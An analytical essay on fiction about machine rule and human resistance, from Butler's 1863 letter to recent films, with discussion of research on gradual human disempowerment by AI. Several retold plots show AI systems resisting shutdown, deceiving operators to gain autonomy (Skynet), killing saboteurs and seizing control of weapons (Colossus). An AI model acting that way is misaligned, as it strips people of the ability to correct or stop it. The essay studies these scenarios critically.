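# Human resistance to superintelligent AI in fiction: loss of control, dependence and the value of autonomy

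## The stories and the plot they share

In one branch of science fiction, intelligent machines gain power over people and some people resist. The English writer Samuel Butler published the idea in 1863, in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, and novelists, playwrights, comic artists and film-makers have used it since. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) are probably the best-known examples. Recent examples include Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) and Gore Verbinski's film *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026).

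Both halves of the definition matter. The androids in *Blade Runner* (1982) are dangerous, but they are fugitives from the police and govern nobody. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), a computer becomes something close to God, and no character minds. Neither work fits the definition squarely. One unhappy person is enough to meet the second half, even if their objection is slight or unsuccessful. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, is a borderline case because HAL has no power beyond the ship.

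A *superintelligence* is a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. *Machine rule* means that machines make the decisions that bind people, whether by force, law or habit. A story can have either without the other. The Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) runs every detail of human life but shows no sign of superintelligence, while the operating systems in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) outgrow their owners but leave without taking control. The word "singularity" blurs this distinction. Eden Gordon's *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (Mental Floss, 2026) defines it both as the instant when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and as the moment when technological growth escapes human control.

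In fiction, greater intelligence and being in charge often go together. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) attributes this partly to an old habit of equating intelligence with dominance, which he thinks fosters fears of superintelligence. That habit may well explain why the step from "cleverer" to "in charge" feels so natural to readers. But the step isn't necessarily mistaken, since a machine that plans and persuades better than anyone would at least have the means to take charge.

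The usual plot has four stages. People delegate tasks to a machine because it does them better or more cheaply. The machine gains control, and people can no longer correct, stop or replace it without losses they could not bear. Then someone notices, and someone, often the same person, resists. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) has all four stages in order. Humanity lives on a cruise ship in space, with all thinking "passed on to computers", as the Associated Press puts it in a list of AI films carried by WTOP. The captain discovers that the autopilot, AUTO, has a standing order never to return the passengers to Earth, so he wrestles it for the wheel and switches it off.

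Other stories vary these stages. In *The Terminator*, people try to shut down Skynet, a military computer, before it has taken over anything, and the attempt sets off a nuclear war. Forster's Machine breaks down by itself, and the one young man who has seen through it plays no part. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the hero notices the danger early but fails to stop the robots. At the end he sits with his hands in his lap because the robots allow him to do nothing else.

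### From Butler to 2026

Stories about artificial beings are far older than this plot. The Royal Society's findings from four workshops on AI narratives in 2017 and 2018 trace imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. An anthropological paper, *Culture in the Code* (2026), adds Pandora and the bronze giant Talos, and finds that Greek myth and current talk about AI share the premise that a made creature will either serve obediently or turn on its maker. Butler added the idea, taken from Darwin, that machines evolve, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) a country has banned machinery to stop it from evolving any further.

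In the first half of the twentieth century, the idea spread to magazines and the stage. Forster's story, published in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in 1909, describes people who live alone in underground cells, where the Machine feeds and connects them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", nearly all of humanity is killed. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" appeared in the pulp magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. Williamson's robots of 1947 are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they forbid anything risky. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that run the world economy quietly move their opponents out of positions where they could do damage.

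Artificial intelligence began to appear often in fiction only in the 1950s, according to *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)* (Beentjes, 2023), a Leiden master's thesis that used computational methods on novels of the period. The timing fits both the history of the science, whose founding conference was held at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the Cold War. The fictional machines of the 1960s are mostly large, governmental and armed. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a telephone network becomes conscious and interferes with military systems. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set long after a human war against thinking machines. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966, filmed in 1970), the United States gives a computer control of its missiles, and the computer uses them to impose peace on everyone. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"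 (1967), a mad military computer keeps five people alive to torture them. In Japan, Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68) depicted cities governed by computers. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), by contrast, a computer joins a revolt against human rulers, but it loses its self-awareness near the end of the war, so nobody has to live under it.

Films then made the plot familiar to people who didn't read science fiction. *The Terminator* was followed by *The Matrix*, in which humans live in a simulation while machines draw power from their bodies. In *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer concludes that its duty to protect humanity requires it to run humanity's affairs. *WALL-E*, the last film of the period, tells the gentlest version of the plot.

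Since then, stories have placed AI in the phone and the cabinet office. *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) pits a quarrelling family against a voice assistant. In the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), a nun fights a world-dominating AI. In Verbinski's film *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), according to Apple TV's summary, a man from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner and has one night to recruit the right customers against a rogue AI. The Pitch's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die has human flaws* groups the film with *Mrs. Davis* in a run of "wonderfully bonkers" stories about AI.

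In Nayler's more sober novel, Western countries have ceded government to AI Prime Ministers, a change the characters call "the Rationalization". According to The Irish Times (2025), a generation of peace and prosperity seems to lie ahead until one of the artificial minds malfunctions and steers the West towards conflict with an authoritarian Federation. Lilia, a young scientist in exile, may have the means to subvert the machines. *Where the Axe is Buried (SF)* (2025) calls the Prime Ministers benevolent dictators and considers the premise extremely unlikely, though useful for thinking about politics. The transfer of power is more ordinary than in *Colossus*, because people don't hand over an arsenal but change their form of government to one that looks more efficient.

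### Sudden or gradual, hostile or benevolent

Two questions separate most of these works: how fast control passes, and what the machine wants for the people under it.

| Work | How control passes | The machine's stance towards people |
|---|---|---|
| Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Gradually, over generations | Caretaker, without malice |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Suddenly, soon after the robots arrive | Benevolent to the point of suffocation |
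| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Gradually, through economic management | Benevolent |
| Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | Suddenly, once it has the missiles | Benevolent by its own account; kills to enforce peace |
| Tezuka, *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68) | Complete when the story opens | Governs, then destroys everyone |
| Cameron, *The Terminator* (1984) | Suddenly, by nuclear war | Hostile |
| Pixar, *WALL-E* (2008) | Gradually, over centuries | Caretaker under an old human order |
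| Nayler, *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) | By political choice, before the story opens | Benevolent until one mind malfunctions |
| Verbinski, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) | Suddenly; the heroes have one night | Hostile |

The stories are too few and too deliberately chosen for counts to mean much, but no row combines a gradual takeover with a hostile machine, and it is hard to think of a famous story that does. *R.U.R.* comes close, since people there give up work over many years, but the revolt itself is quick. One plausible reason is that people would have time to notice and stop a hostile machine that advanced slowly, so an author who wants a slow takeover has to supply a machine that nobody wishes to stop. Objecting to such a machine is harder to justify. John Connor, who leads the human fighters against Skynet, needs no argument for fighting, but Forster's rebel and Williamson's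 hero object to a machine that feeds them and keeps them safe, and their neighbours think them ungrateful or ill.

Some of the labels in the table are debatable. Whether Colossus is benevolent depends on whether a peace maintained by executions counts as good for people, and Nayler's malfunctioning mind may have no attitude towards anyone. "Benevolent" here means only that the machine tries to do what it believes is good for people.

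### Four hopes and four fears

The most widely used classification in this area covers much more than takeover stories. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

People hope that AI will give them much longer lives (immortality), but fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity). They hope to be free of work (ease), but fear that a world that does not need their work will not need them (obsolescence). They hope that machines will fulfil their desires (gratification), but fear that humans will no longer need one another (alienation). They hope that AI will give them power over others (dominance), but fear that it will turn against them (uprising). The 1960s stories about defence computers fit the last pair almost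 perfectly, because a government builds a machine to dominate a rival and then loses control of it. *WALL-E* is mostly about ease and obsolescence. Forster wrote about alienation long before computers existed. His characters live in cells, can call anyone on Earth and cannot bear to be touched.

Cave and Dihal put the notion of control between each hope and its corresponding fear. In the description of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal gives a reason why the hope would turn into the fear. A machine would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and those qualities would give it the autonomy to choose not to. For example, a general who wants a computer to win his wars needs one that can judge a situation for itself, and it may come to judge him as well.

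This works well for dominance and uprising, but less well for the other pairs, where the fear can come true without any disobedience. The chairs and screens on the ship in *WALL-E* give the passengers what they ask for, and the passengers have forgotten how to walk. People could also become inhuman, redundant or lonely with the help of machines that always obeyed them. So if control is to separate the hope from the fear in all four pairs, it has to include whether people could still change their minds, and then do without the machine, as well as whether the machine obeys. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024), an analysis of opinion on Twitter, places the loss of human control under the dominance and uprising pair alone, and narrows that pair to military uses of AI. On such a reading, half of the works in the table above would hardly count as being about control.

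Cave and Dihal also argue that these perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when the perceptions are quite detached from the actual technology.

### Outside the English-speaking world

The 300 works are mainly Anglophone and Western, so the four pairs don't represent the hopes and fears of humanity as a whole. *Culture in the Code* argues that Silicon Valley's origin stories are also products of a particular culture, and probably owe most to mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English; once such a picture dominates, it is hard even to think of others. Beth Singler, who studies stories about AI, complains in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that young white men write most of these narratives for other young white men.

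The fear of machine rule may also have its own Western history. According to Noema's *Uncanny Valets*, robots came to stand for the loss of free will in the West because automation threatened workers both as a replacement for them and as a model for how managers should treat those who remained. The essay connects this fear with Western stereotypes of the East as a place of bureaucratic control.

Cave and Dihal later contributed to a broader survey, *Imagining AI* (2023), whose 25 chapters are organized by region. In it, Anton Pervushin writes about evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction, Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee about the stories of Satyajit Ray, Bing Song about how Chinese philosophy affects imagined AI futures, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White about Japanese engineers who try to build robots with "heart".

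Tezuka's *Phoenix: Future* opens with the familiar plot, which could be that of an American film of the same decade, but ends far from it. Derik Badman's *Phoenix Volume 2* gives the fullest account in English. In the year 3404, the surface of the Earth is nearly dead and humanity lives in five underground cities. A computer, Hallelujah, runs one of them and even handles disputes over nostalgic clothing and food. An official, Roc, leaves his girlfriend because Hallelujah tells him to, and is furious about it afterwards. His subordinate Masato is ordered to kill the shape-shifting alien he loves, but he refuses and flees with her to the surface.

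Then Hallelujah quarrels with the computer of another city, the quarrel becomes a nuclear war, and everyone in all five cities dies, the computers included. Masato's refusal has saved nobody. He survives alone for ages, fails to make new life by science, and at last puts a few elements into the sea and lets evolution start again. Intelligent slugs arise, build cities and wipe themselves out. Humans return after them, and the phoenix of the title hopes that this time they will recognise their mistakes. Badman reads the ending as Buddhist. The humans never have a chance of defeating the machines, and winning would not have helped much, because the phoenix blames the catastrophe on a mistaken course that mankind had taken, and the computers look more like a symptom of that than the cause.

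*Phoenix* is only one manga and may not support a broad conclusion. Mike Crandol considers the drawbacks of government by machines one of its plain themes, but he also sees in it a jab at the Japan of the 1950s and 60s, torn between nostalgia and rapid modernisation. Manga was open to foreign influence, and Crandol notes how much Tezuka's drawing owed to Disney. In Katsuhiro Otomo's unfinished manga *Fireball* (1979), a supercomputer secretly runs a city while freedom fighters try to expose and sabotage it, which is almost the same plot as in the Western stories. The Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) resembles Williamson's work. Its robots set out to make a planet's people happy, remove whatever seems to stand in the way, including the urge to reproduce, and leave the planet empty.

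## Loss of control: by revolt, by decision or little by little

People control a machine by being able to correct, stop or replace it. Correcting it means changing what it does while leaving it in place, and replacing it means giving its work to another machine or to human beings. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer do any of these things without consequences they could not bear.

One power is often enough to keep some control. A city that cannot reprogram its traffic computer, but can switch it off and send police officers to the crossroads, still has clumsy control of its traffic. But the powers also affect one another. People can stop a machine without much disruption only if something else can take over its work, so the amount of disruption depends largely on their power to replace it.

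The words about cost matter because someone willing to lose everything can stop almost any machine. They also make loss of control a matter of degree, so people may reasonably disagree about what is bearable.

Malfunction is the first of three other troubles that resemble loss of control. In *2001*, the computer HAL reports a fault that does not exist and then kills most of the crew, but the surviving astronaut gets into its memory room and shuts it down. People keep control despite the malfunction and the deaths. Conversely, a machine can be out of control while working exactly as its engineers intended.

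Misuse and unpopularity are also different from loss of control. If a president used an obedient computer to terrorise the world, the world would have lost its freedom, but a human could still correct, stop or replace the machine. Everyone may hate the computer that assigns school places, but the council still controls it if the council can get rid of it next month.

### Revolt: Skynet

*The Terminator* (1984) shows very little of how Skynet took over. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, has to explain it to the Los Angeles police, and a psychologist decides he is insane. In the interview, as Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* records it, Reese calls the enemy a computer defence system built for SAC-NORAD, the commands responsible for America's nuclear forces and air defence.

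In the 1991 sequel, as Filmsite's *Terminator 2* recounts, an engineer named Miles Dyson invents a revolutionary microprocessor. His employer, Cyberdyne Systems, uses it to build Skynet for the military, which removes human decisions from strategic defence. When Skynet becomes self-aware in late August 1997, its operators try to unplug it, and it launches missiles at Russia. Russia's counterstrike destroys Skynet's enemies in the United States, and three billion people die.

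The operators can still unplug Skynet, but they learn too late that the consequences of doing so have become much worse. Their last chance to keep control therefore came earlier, when the military took people out of the launch decision. Until then, the United States would have lost only a computer by unplugging Skynet.

The film's heroes place the decisive moment even earlier. They persuade Dyson to help them destroy his research and the surviving parts of the first Terminator, on which he based the chip. A self-aware Skynet could hardly have started a nuclear war without missiles, but a machine that plans and persuades well might get hold of them later, so withholding them might not have been enough. In the third film (2003), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3*, Skynet is already self-aware when it spreads a computer virus to trick the American military into granting it autonomy.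 The officers could have refused, but they consent because Skynet offers to solve an emergency that it created. This Skynet therefore gains power by deceiving people into handing it over, and revolts afterwards.

### Handover: Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States government willingly gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer designed by Charles Forbin, believing that an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than frightened people. In the novel, the President is glad to be rid of the burden and dismisses Forbin's doubts.

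The computer Colossus sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains. In the film it has its own nuclear reactor, and a belt of radiation keeps everyone out, including its owners. They are shut out deliberately, in case an enemy tries to bully or bribe them into switching off the deterrent, but this also leaves them unable to stop it themselves.

Colossus's first act is to announce that the Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian. It then asks for a line to Guardian. Both governments agree, and the Americans hope to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with simple multiplication and soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. Alarmed, the leaders cut the line. The machines demand it back, the leaders refuse, and each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The governments give in and restore the line. In the film, Colossus shoots down the missile heading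 for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Each government then tells its public a cover story.

Forbin now reasons that Colossus controls people only through the missiles. He cannot reach the machine, so he plans to disarm the missiles instead. During routine maintenance, technicians will secretly replace the warheads' triggers with fakes, which the governments expect to take three years. Meanwhile, some programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, but it detects them and has them executed.

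The computer has been watching the technicians as well. In a worldwide broadcast it calls itself the voice of world control, then detonates two of the missiles they have been working on, killing thousands. (In the novel it also fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.) It orders an even larger computer to be built on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants must leave, and assures Forbin that he will come to love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!", which in the novel is "Never?"

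People last had a chance to keep control just before the President switched Colossus on. By the time it asked for the link to Guardian, it already had the missiles and the protection of the mountain, so if the leaders had refused, it could have made the same threat a little sooner. Agreeing to the link still did some harm, because two rival computers might have held each other in check.

A deliberate, authorised handover can be reversible. A government could put a computer in charge of its missiles for a year, keep the key to the computer room and review the decision at the end. This would probably be foolish, but the government could still take back control. Colossus's owners gave up that option in the original design.

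In the stories of both Skynet and Colossus, a government gives a computer nuclear weapons because it trusts the computer's judgement more than its own. The stories differ in how people lose their last power, the ability to shut the computer down. Skynet attacks the people who try to do so, whereas Colossus's owners built it with no way to shut it down.

### Little by little

On the third route, people lose control little by little, without a revolt or a decision to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins with the question of why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by boycotting a company. Kulveit and his co-authors think it may matter more that these institutions cannot run without people, though this is less visible.

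A state needs its citizens' taxes, work and a good deal of voluntary obedience. Because it needs capable workers and willing soldiers, it has reason to educate its citizens and has often had reason to extend political rights to them. Even a dictator depends on guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself from the profits and has less reason to care whether citizens are productive. Automated police and soldiers do not sympathise with a crowd. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may need an AI system to tell them what the rules are. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on how the country is governed.

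The economy depends on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If machines do the work, that link weakens. The state could tax the machines' profits and share out the money, but people would then depend on it for their income when it no longer needed them.

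*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition would lead people to give up control little by little. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps its generals and officials in charge may fall behind a rival that relies on machines. Companies that profit from the change can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising for more of it. For a long time, people may stay rich or grow richer while having less and less say over what the economy and the state do, which the paper calls *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to obtain even land, energy and food because machines outbid them.

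The best evidence for the mechanism comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their people, whom they barely tax. The pattern is real but has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. The comparison may also understate the danger, since an oil state still needs human police. Beyond such partial cases, the argument has little evidence because, as its authors acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society that could do without its people.

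An owner may be able to correct, stop or replace any single machine, and each machine may do exactly what its owner asks. But people can no longer withdraw from all the machines together without unacceptable harm. They have lost control of the whole arrangement, and making each AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent that.

Gradual loss of control also has no equivalent of the President's switch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of the ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, describes it as involving many AI systems, none of which causes a single defining event. Small disruptions weaken society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. The decline that Kulveit and his co-authors describe could simply continue without such an event. People could have kept control at many points along the way, but each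 time somebody would have had to give up a little money or convenience.

People also lose control slowly in fiction, but for a different reason. Forster's cell-dwellers and the passengers in *WALL-E* are helpless because they have lost the skills to live without the machine. The citizens in *Gradual Disempowerment* could be as skilled as ever and still have no bargaining power, because nobody needs what they can do. The fictional machines also keep feeding people who give them nothing in return. *WALL-E*'s ship does so because its makers programmed it to. In the 2025 paper's scenario, nothing guarantees that people will be fed.

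#### Would people really put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mostly does not challenge the point about taxes and labour. He disputes the premise that society will stay largely passive while all this happens. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, lost influence leads to more lost influence, and nobody pushes back hard enough to slow the process.

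Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on its use. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may organise better than weavers did. He also draws on *reactance*, a psychological term for the urge to win back a freedom one feels slipping away. Some people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may come to hate the whole system, which could lead to open political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

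Kulveit and his co-authors expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. A second objection is that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and Jedlička expects them to keep diverging. His term *social singularity* means the point at which the expectation of superintelligence alone changes society enough to redirect the development of AI. The ban on machinery in Butler's *Erewhon* is an early fictional example of one.

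The charge of passivity against *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly unfair, because the paper mostly assumes that resistance would be weak, not absent. It considers whether people would notice and stop the process, and concludes that they might well fail, because those who hold out lose to those who don't, and because automated surveillance could break up protests before they grow.

Timing probably matters most. A strike works while the employer needs the strikers, and in 2023 the studios still needed writers. AI is supposed to remove that leverage later, so people who wait to fight until they feel the loss may have little left to withhold. Jedlička himself says that revolts like the Luddites' often had only a short-lived direct effect, so his history is good evidence that people will fight but much weaker evidence that they will win.

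He does not claim that they must win. He writes that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe, and his argument does not rule out a sudden AI takeover. A failed uprising could even strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. His critique therefore challenges the idea that the process would be smooth more than the idea that it could end in disempowerment. That is still a serious correction, because a scenario with riots and rival blocs offers many more chances to change course.

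### Why films prefer a revolt

The 2025 classification describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no defining event. A screenwriter needs both to tell a story in about two hours, and a falling share of GDP is hard to show on screen.

A revolt, unlike gradual disempowerment, gives viewers a villain they can enjoy. Skynet is a computer network, too abstract for that role, so *The Terminator* (1984) gives the part to Arnold Schwarzenegger. His exaggerated physique, according to EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*, represents military technology gone wrong. Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, his study of atomic war in fiction, reports that audiences cheered, and quotes a *Village Voice* reviewer who heard whoops and applause when the Terminator appeared. Brians compares them with the audiences who cheered the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, although the Terminator's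 target was the whole human race.

Box-office results fit the same pattern. *The Terminator* cost $6.5 million and earned more than $9.7 million in its first ten days, according to Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024). The sequel took almost $520 million worldwide. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* cost about $2 million, and its recorded American takings were about $309,000. The comparison is inconclusive, because *Colossus* had a little-known lead and poor distribution, while the 1991 sequel had two stars and the most expensive effects of any film up to then. Still, these figures would give a producer little reason to make another film about a handover of control.

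*WALL-E* is an exception among films because its humans lose control gradually, over centuries. It conveys most of that history through a few old recordings and portraits, however, and its climax is still a fight between the captain and a single machine, AUTO. Written fiction has more room to show gradual change, so Forster can spend pages of "The Machine Stops" on a woman who dislikes looking out of a window.

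### A switch that nobody wants to use

Suppose a country lets a machine set its taxes and run its hospitals. Parliament can switch the machine off by a simple majority vote. Engineers test the switch every year, and a trained civil service stands ready to take over. The machine does its job well, and no voter wants to switch it off. Has the country lost control?

Under the definition used here, people have not lost control if they keep a power but choose not to use it. Voters who re-elect the same mayor six times, for example, could still have chosen someone else. Somebody may dislike the arrangement for reasons other than loss of control, such as the belief that citizens ought to govern themselves.

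Now suppose that parliament disbands the civil service to save money. The switch still works and the opinion polls look the same, but voters now oppose using it because the hospitals would close. This country has lost control, or is close to losing it, although no law has changed and nobody feels oppressed. To distinguish it from the first country, one would have to ask voters why they don't want to use the switch.

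In a third, harder version, the civil service is back, so the country could manage without the machine, but nearly everything voters know about the machine's performance comes from the machine itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which politicians still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. The boards that oversee those systems need further AI systems to do the checking. All three powers are intact on paper, but the people who hold them might never learn of a reason to use them.

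One could widen the definition so that being able to stop a machine includes being able to find out whether one should. But it would be easy to go too far, since voters have always relied on ministers and newspapers for most of what they know, and a country with a bad press can still dismiss its government. A sensible place to draw the line is whether some people can still check the machine's work without relying on the machine, and whether other people would hear what they found. If so, the country in the third version still has control. If every auditor and every newspaper relies on the same system, the yearly test shows only that the switch works, and people have no independent way to find out whether to use it.

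## Dependence: when people can no longer do without the machine

*Dependence* on a machine means that people would suffer great harm if it suddenly disappeared, because they have lost the skills, tools or institutions to do without it. The degree of dependence is the total harm they would suffer before they found another way to manage. A family whose dishwasher breaks loses half an hour a day, but they don't depend on it, however fond of it they are, because they still have a sink and know how to wash a plate.

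The harm also varies with how much notice people get. A hospital that suddenly lost its computers would be in trouble within an hour, but with two years' warning it could print forms and retrain its staff. Most stories remove the machine suddenly, so they show dependence when it is most harmful.

A city can depend heavily on electricity without losing control of it. In a long blackout, the water pumps stop and hospitals can run only until their generators run out of diesel. But the city can repair a faulty power station, close a dirty one and buy its power elsewhere, so it can still correct and replace the systems it depends on.

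Skynet's victims, by contrast, lose control of a machine they hardly depend on. In *Terminator 2*, it has been online for less than four weeks when the nuclear war begins, and hardly anyone could have forgotten how to defend the country without it. If Skynet had vanished in mid-August, the officers could have gone back to the procedures they used in July. Still, dependence makes loss of control more likely, because people have more to lose by stopping the machine.

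In 1932 Raymond Fosdick of the Rockefeller Foundation said that if all machines stopped, half the people in the world would die within a month. Ptak (2018), a bookseller who quotes the remark on his blog, notes that Fosdick left some of his claims unexplained, so the figure is a guess. Fosdick also said that machines had brought into being millions of people who might otherwise never have been born. This complicates the definition of dependence a little. Hand tools never fed so many people, so a large population can depend on machines even if nobody has forgotten any skills, because it never had the means to live without them.

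### Butler's case for destroying the machines

Samuel Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer when he sent his letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in June 1863. He signed it "Cellarius". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines have improved far faster than plants and animals. Butler compares the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.
2. They improve by a kind of selection. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals.
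3. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves. Butler expects this self-regulation to become for machines what intellect has been for human beings.
4. In the course of ages, machines will therefore become the superior race, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.
5. More people spend their lives tending and improving machines every day, so the change has already begun.

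Butler expects the machines to treat people about as well as a sensible farmer treats his animals, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He even thinks that people would probably be better off tame than wild. Yet he ends by demanding immediate war to the death against every machine. If this is impossible, he argues, the impossibility proves "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

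The reply is clever, but it proves less than Butler claims. If people cannot destroy their machines without serious harm to themselves, they depend on the machines, but it doesn't follow that they serve them. People depend on wheat in the same way, and few would conclude that wheat governs them. To get from dependence to supremacy, Butler needs to show that self-regulation will grow into something like intellect, and he offers little more than a trend as evidence. That premise was weak in 1863, when his best examples were watches and steam engines, though it has aged better than the rest of the letter.

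Butler says in his preface to *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The narrator walks into an unknown country and soon goes to prison, partly because he is carrying a watch. He later learns that a professor once persuaded the nation to give up modern machinery, and he translates the professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

The professor argues more carefully than Cellarius. He answers the objection that machines have no consciousness by pointing out that a mollusc has little, and its simplest ancestors had less. When others object that machines cannot reproduce without human help, he replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He also makes an argument about competition that is missing from Cellarius's letter. Anyone who fails to use the best machinery falls behind those who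 do, and suffers for it, so no one can safely hold back alone.

He also measures dependence by what would happen if people lost their machines. He thinks humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished, down to the last knife and rag of clothing, together with all the food that machines had helped to produce and all knowledge of how to make new ones. For this reason he asks his countrymen to destroy only the machines they can spare, whereas Cellarius wanted them all destroyed. He fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists.

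The Erewhonians got rid of every invention of the previous 271 years. They settled on this number after arguing for several years over a mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which the washerwomen wanted to keep. The mangle was just recent enough to be included. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have killed half the population, and the law now punishes anyone who invents or improves a machine.

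The remedy makes some sense as an answer to dependence. The Erewhonians went back to tools that had been in use for centuries, so they could expect to find people who knew how to use them. But the ban can never end, because if they left even one clever clockmaker alone, the professor's argument about selection and competition would apply again.

Butler includes a good reply from a second Erewhonian writer, who regards machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade lengthens a man's forearm, and fearing dependence on it makes no more sense than fearing dependence on the arm. The comparison fits a spade, which adds to the user's strength, better than it fits a mechanical digger, whose driver may lose the ability to dig by hand after twenty years of sitting still.

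### Contact, courage and the wish to act

Butler wrote more about who would be in charge than about how being looked after by machines affects people. Later writers made this effect their main subject, and they disagree about what people lose.

Much of what people lose in *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is contact with one another and with the physical world. Vashti, who lectures on music from her underground room, knows several thousand people. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him, she opens the wall, but the sight of the tunnel outside frightens her and she returns to her chair. She finally takes an airship to see him. When she stumbles on board, an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, and Vashti is outraged, because people no longer touch one another. Another passenger drops his book and, instead of picking it up, feels the muscles of his arm to see why they have failed him.

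Forster shows that Vashti has also lost her courage. Near the end, the lights are failing, the air is foul and the buttons in her room no longer work. The door still opens because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. She looks out at the people crawling and screaming in the tunnel, shuts the door again and sits down to wait. Going out would probably not have saved her, but she cannot bear the people who are now only a few steps away. She reaches Kuno, who is dying in the tunnel, only because she later hits the door switch by accident.

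John W. Campbell worried more that people would lose the wish to act. Telltale Books' *The Machine* records that he published "The Machine" in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. According to mporcius (2021), a blogger who reviews old science fiction, the story tells of a people on a distant planet who built the Machine thousands of years ago and ordered it to make their lives better. It did all their work, and over many generations they became ignorant and began to worship it. The Machine concluded that its help was harming them, so it left.

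The Machine reached Earth in the 1950s, wiped out disease and took over the government and the economy. By the early twenty-second century, nearly everyone spends the day lounging about or playing games. A few people have taken up old skills as a hobby, and one of them, Tal Mason, has just built a 1940s aeroplane and refined the fuel for it. Then the air cars and food dispensers stop all over the world. The Machine explains that it is leaving for humanity's own good. It says that many individuals will die, but the race will survive because the hobbyists know how to grow food.

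Most people turn savage, and some eat one another. Mason's group moves north to an abandoned city, repairs what it finds there and learns to farm. A few generations later, their descendants drift back south, where they can pick food off the trees. They give up work and thought, and worship the memory of the Machine under the name "Gaht".

This ending puzzles mporcius, who wonders whether Mason's effort was for nothing. It also shifts the blame away from the Machine, which has been gone for generations when people sink back into idleness. Campbell must therefore think that an easy life does the damage, whether a machine or a fruit tree provides it. If he is right, the Machine's departure was a poor remedy, because the fruit trees remained. The sudden savagery is also hard to believe. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters for decades, argued that panic is rare in them and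 that people mostly help one another. But nobody has studied a disaster in which the whole world lost its food supply on the same day.

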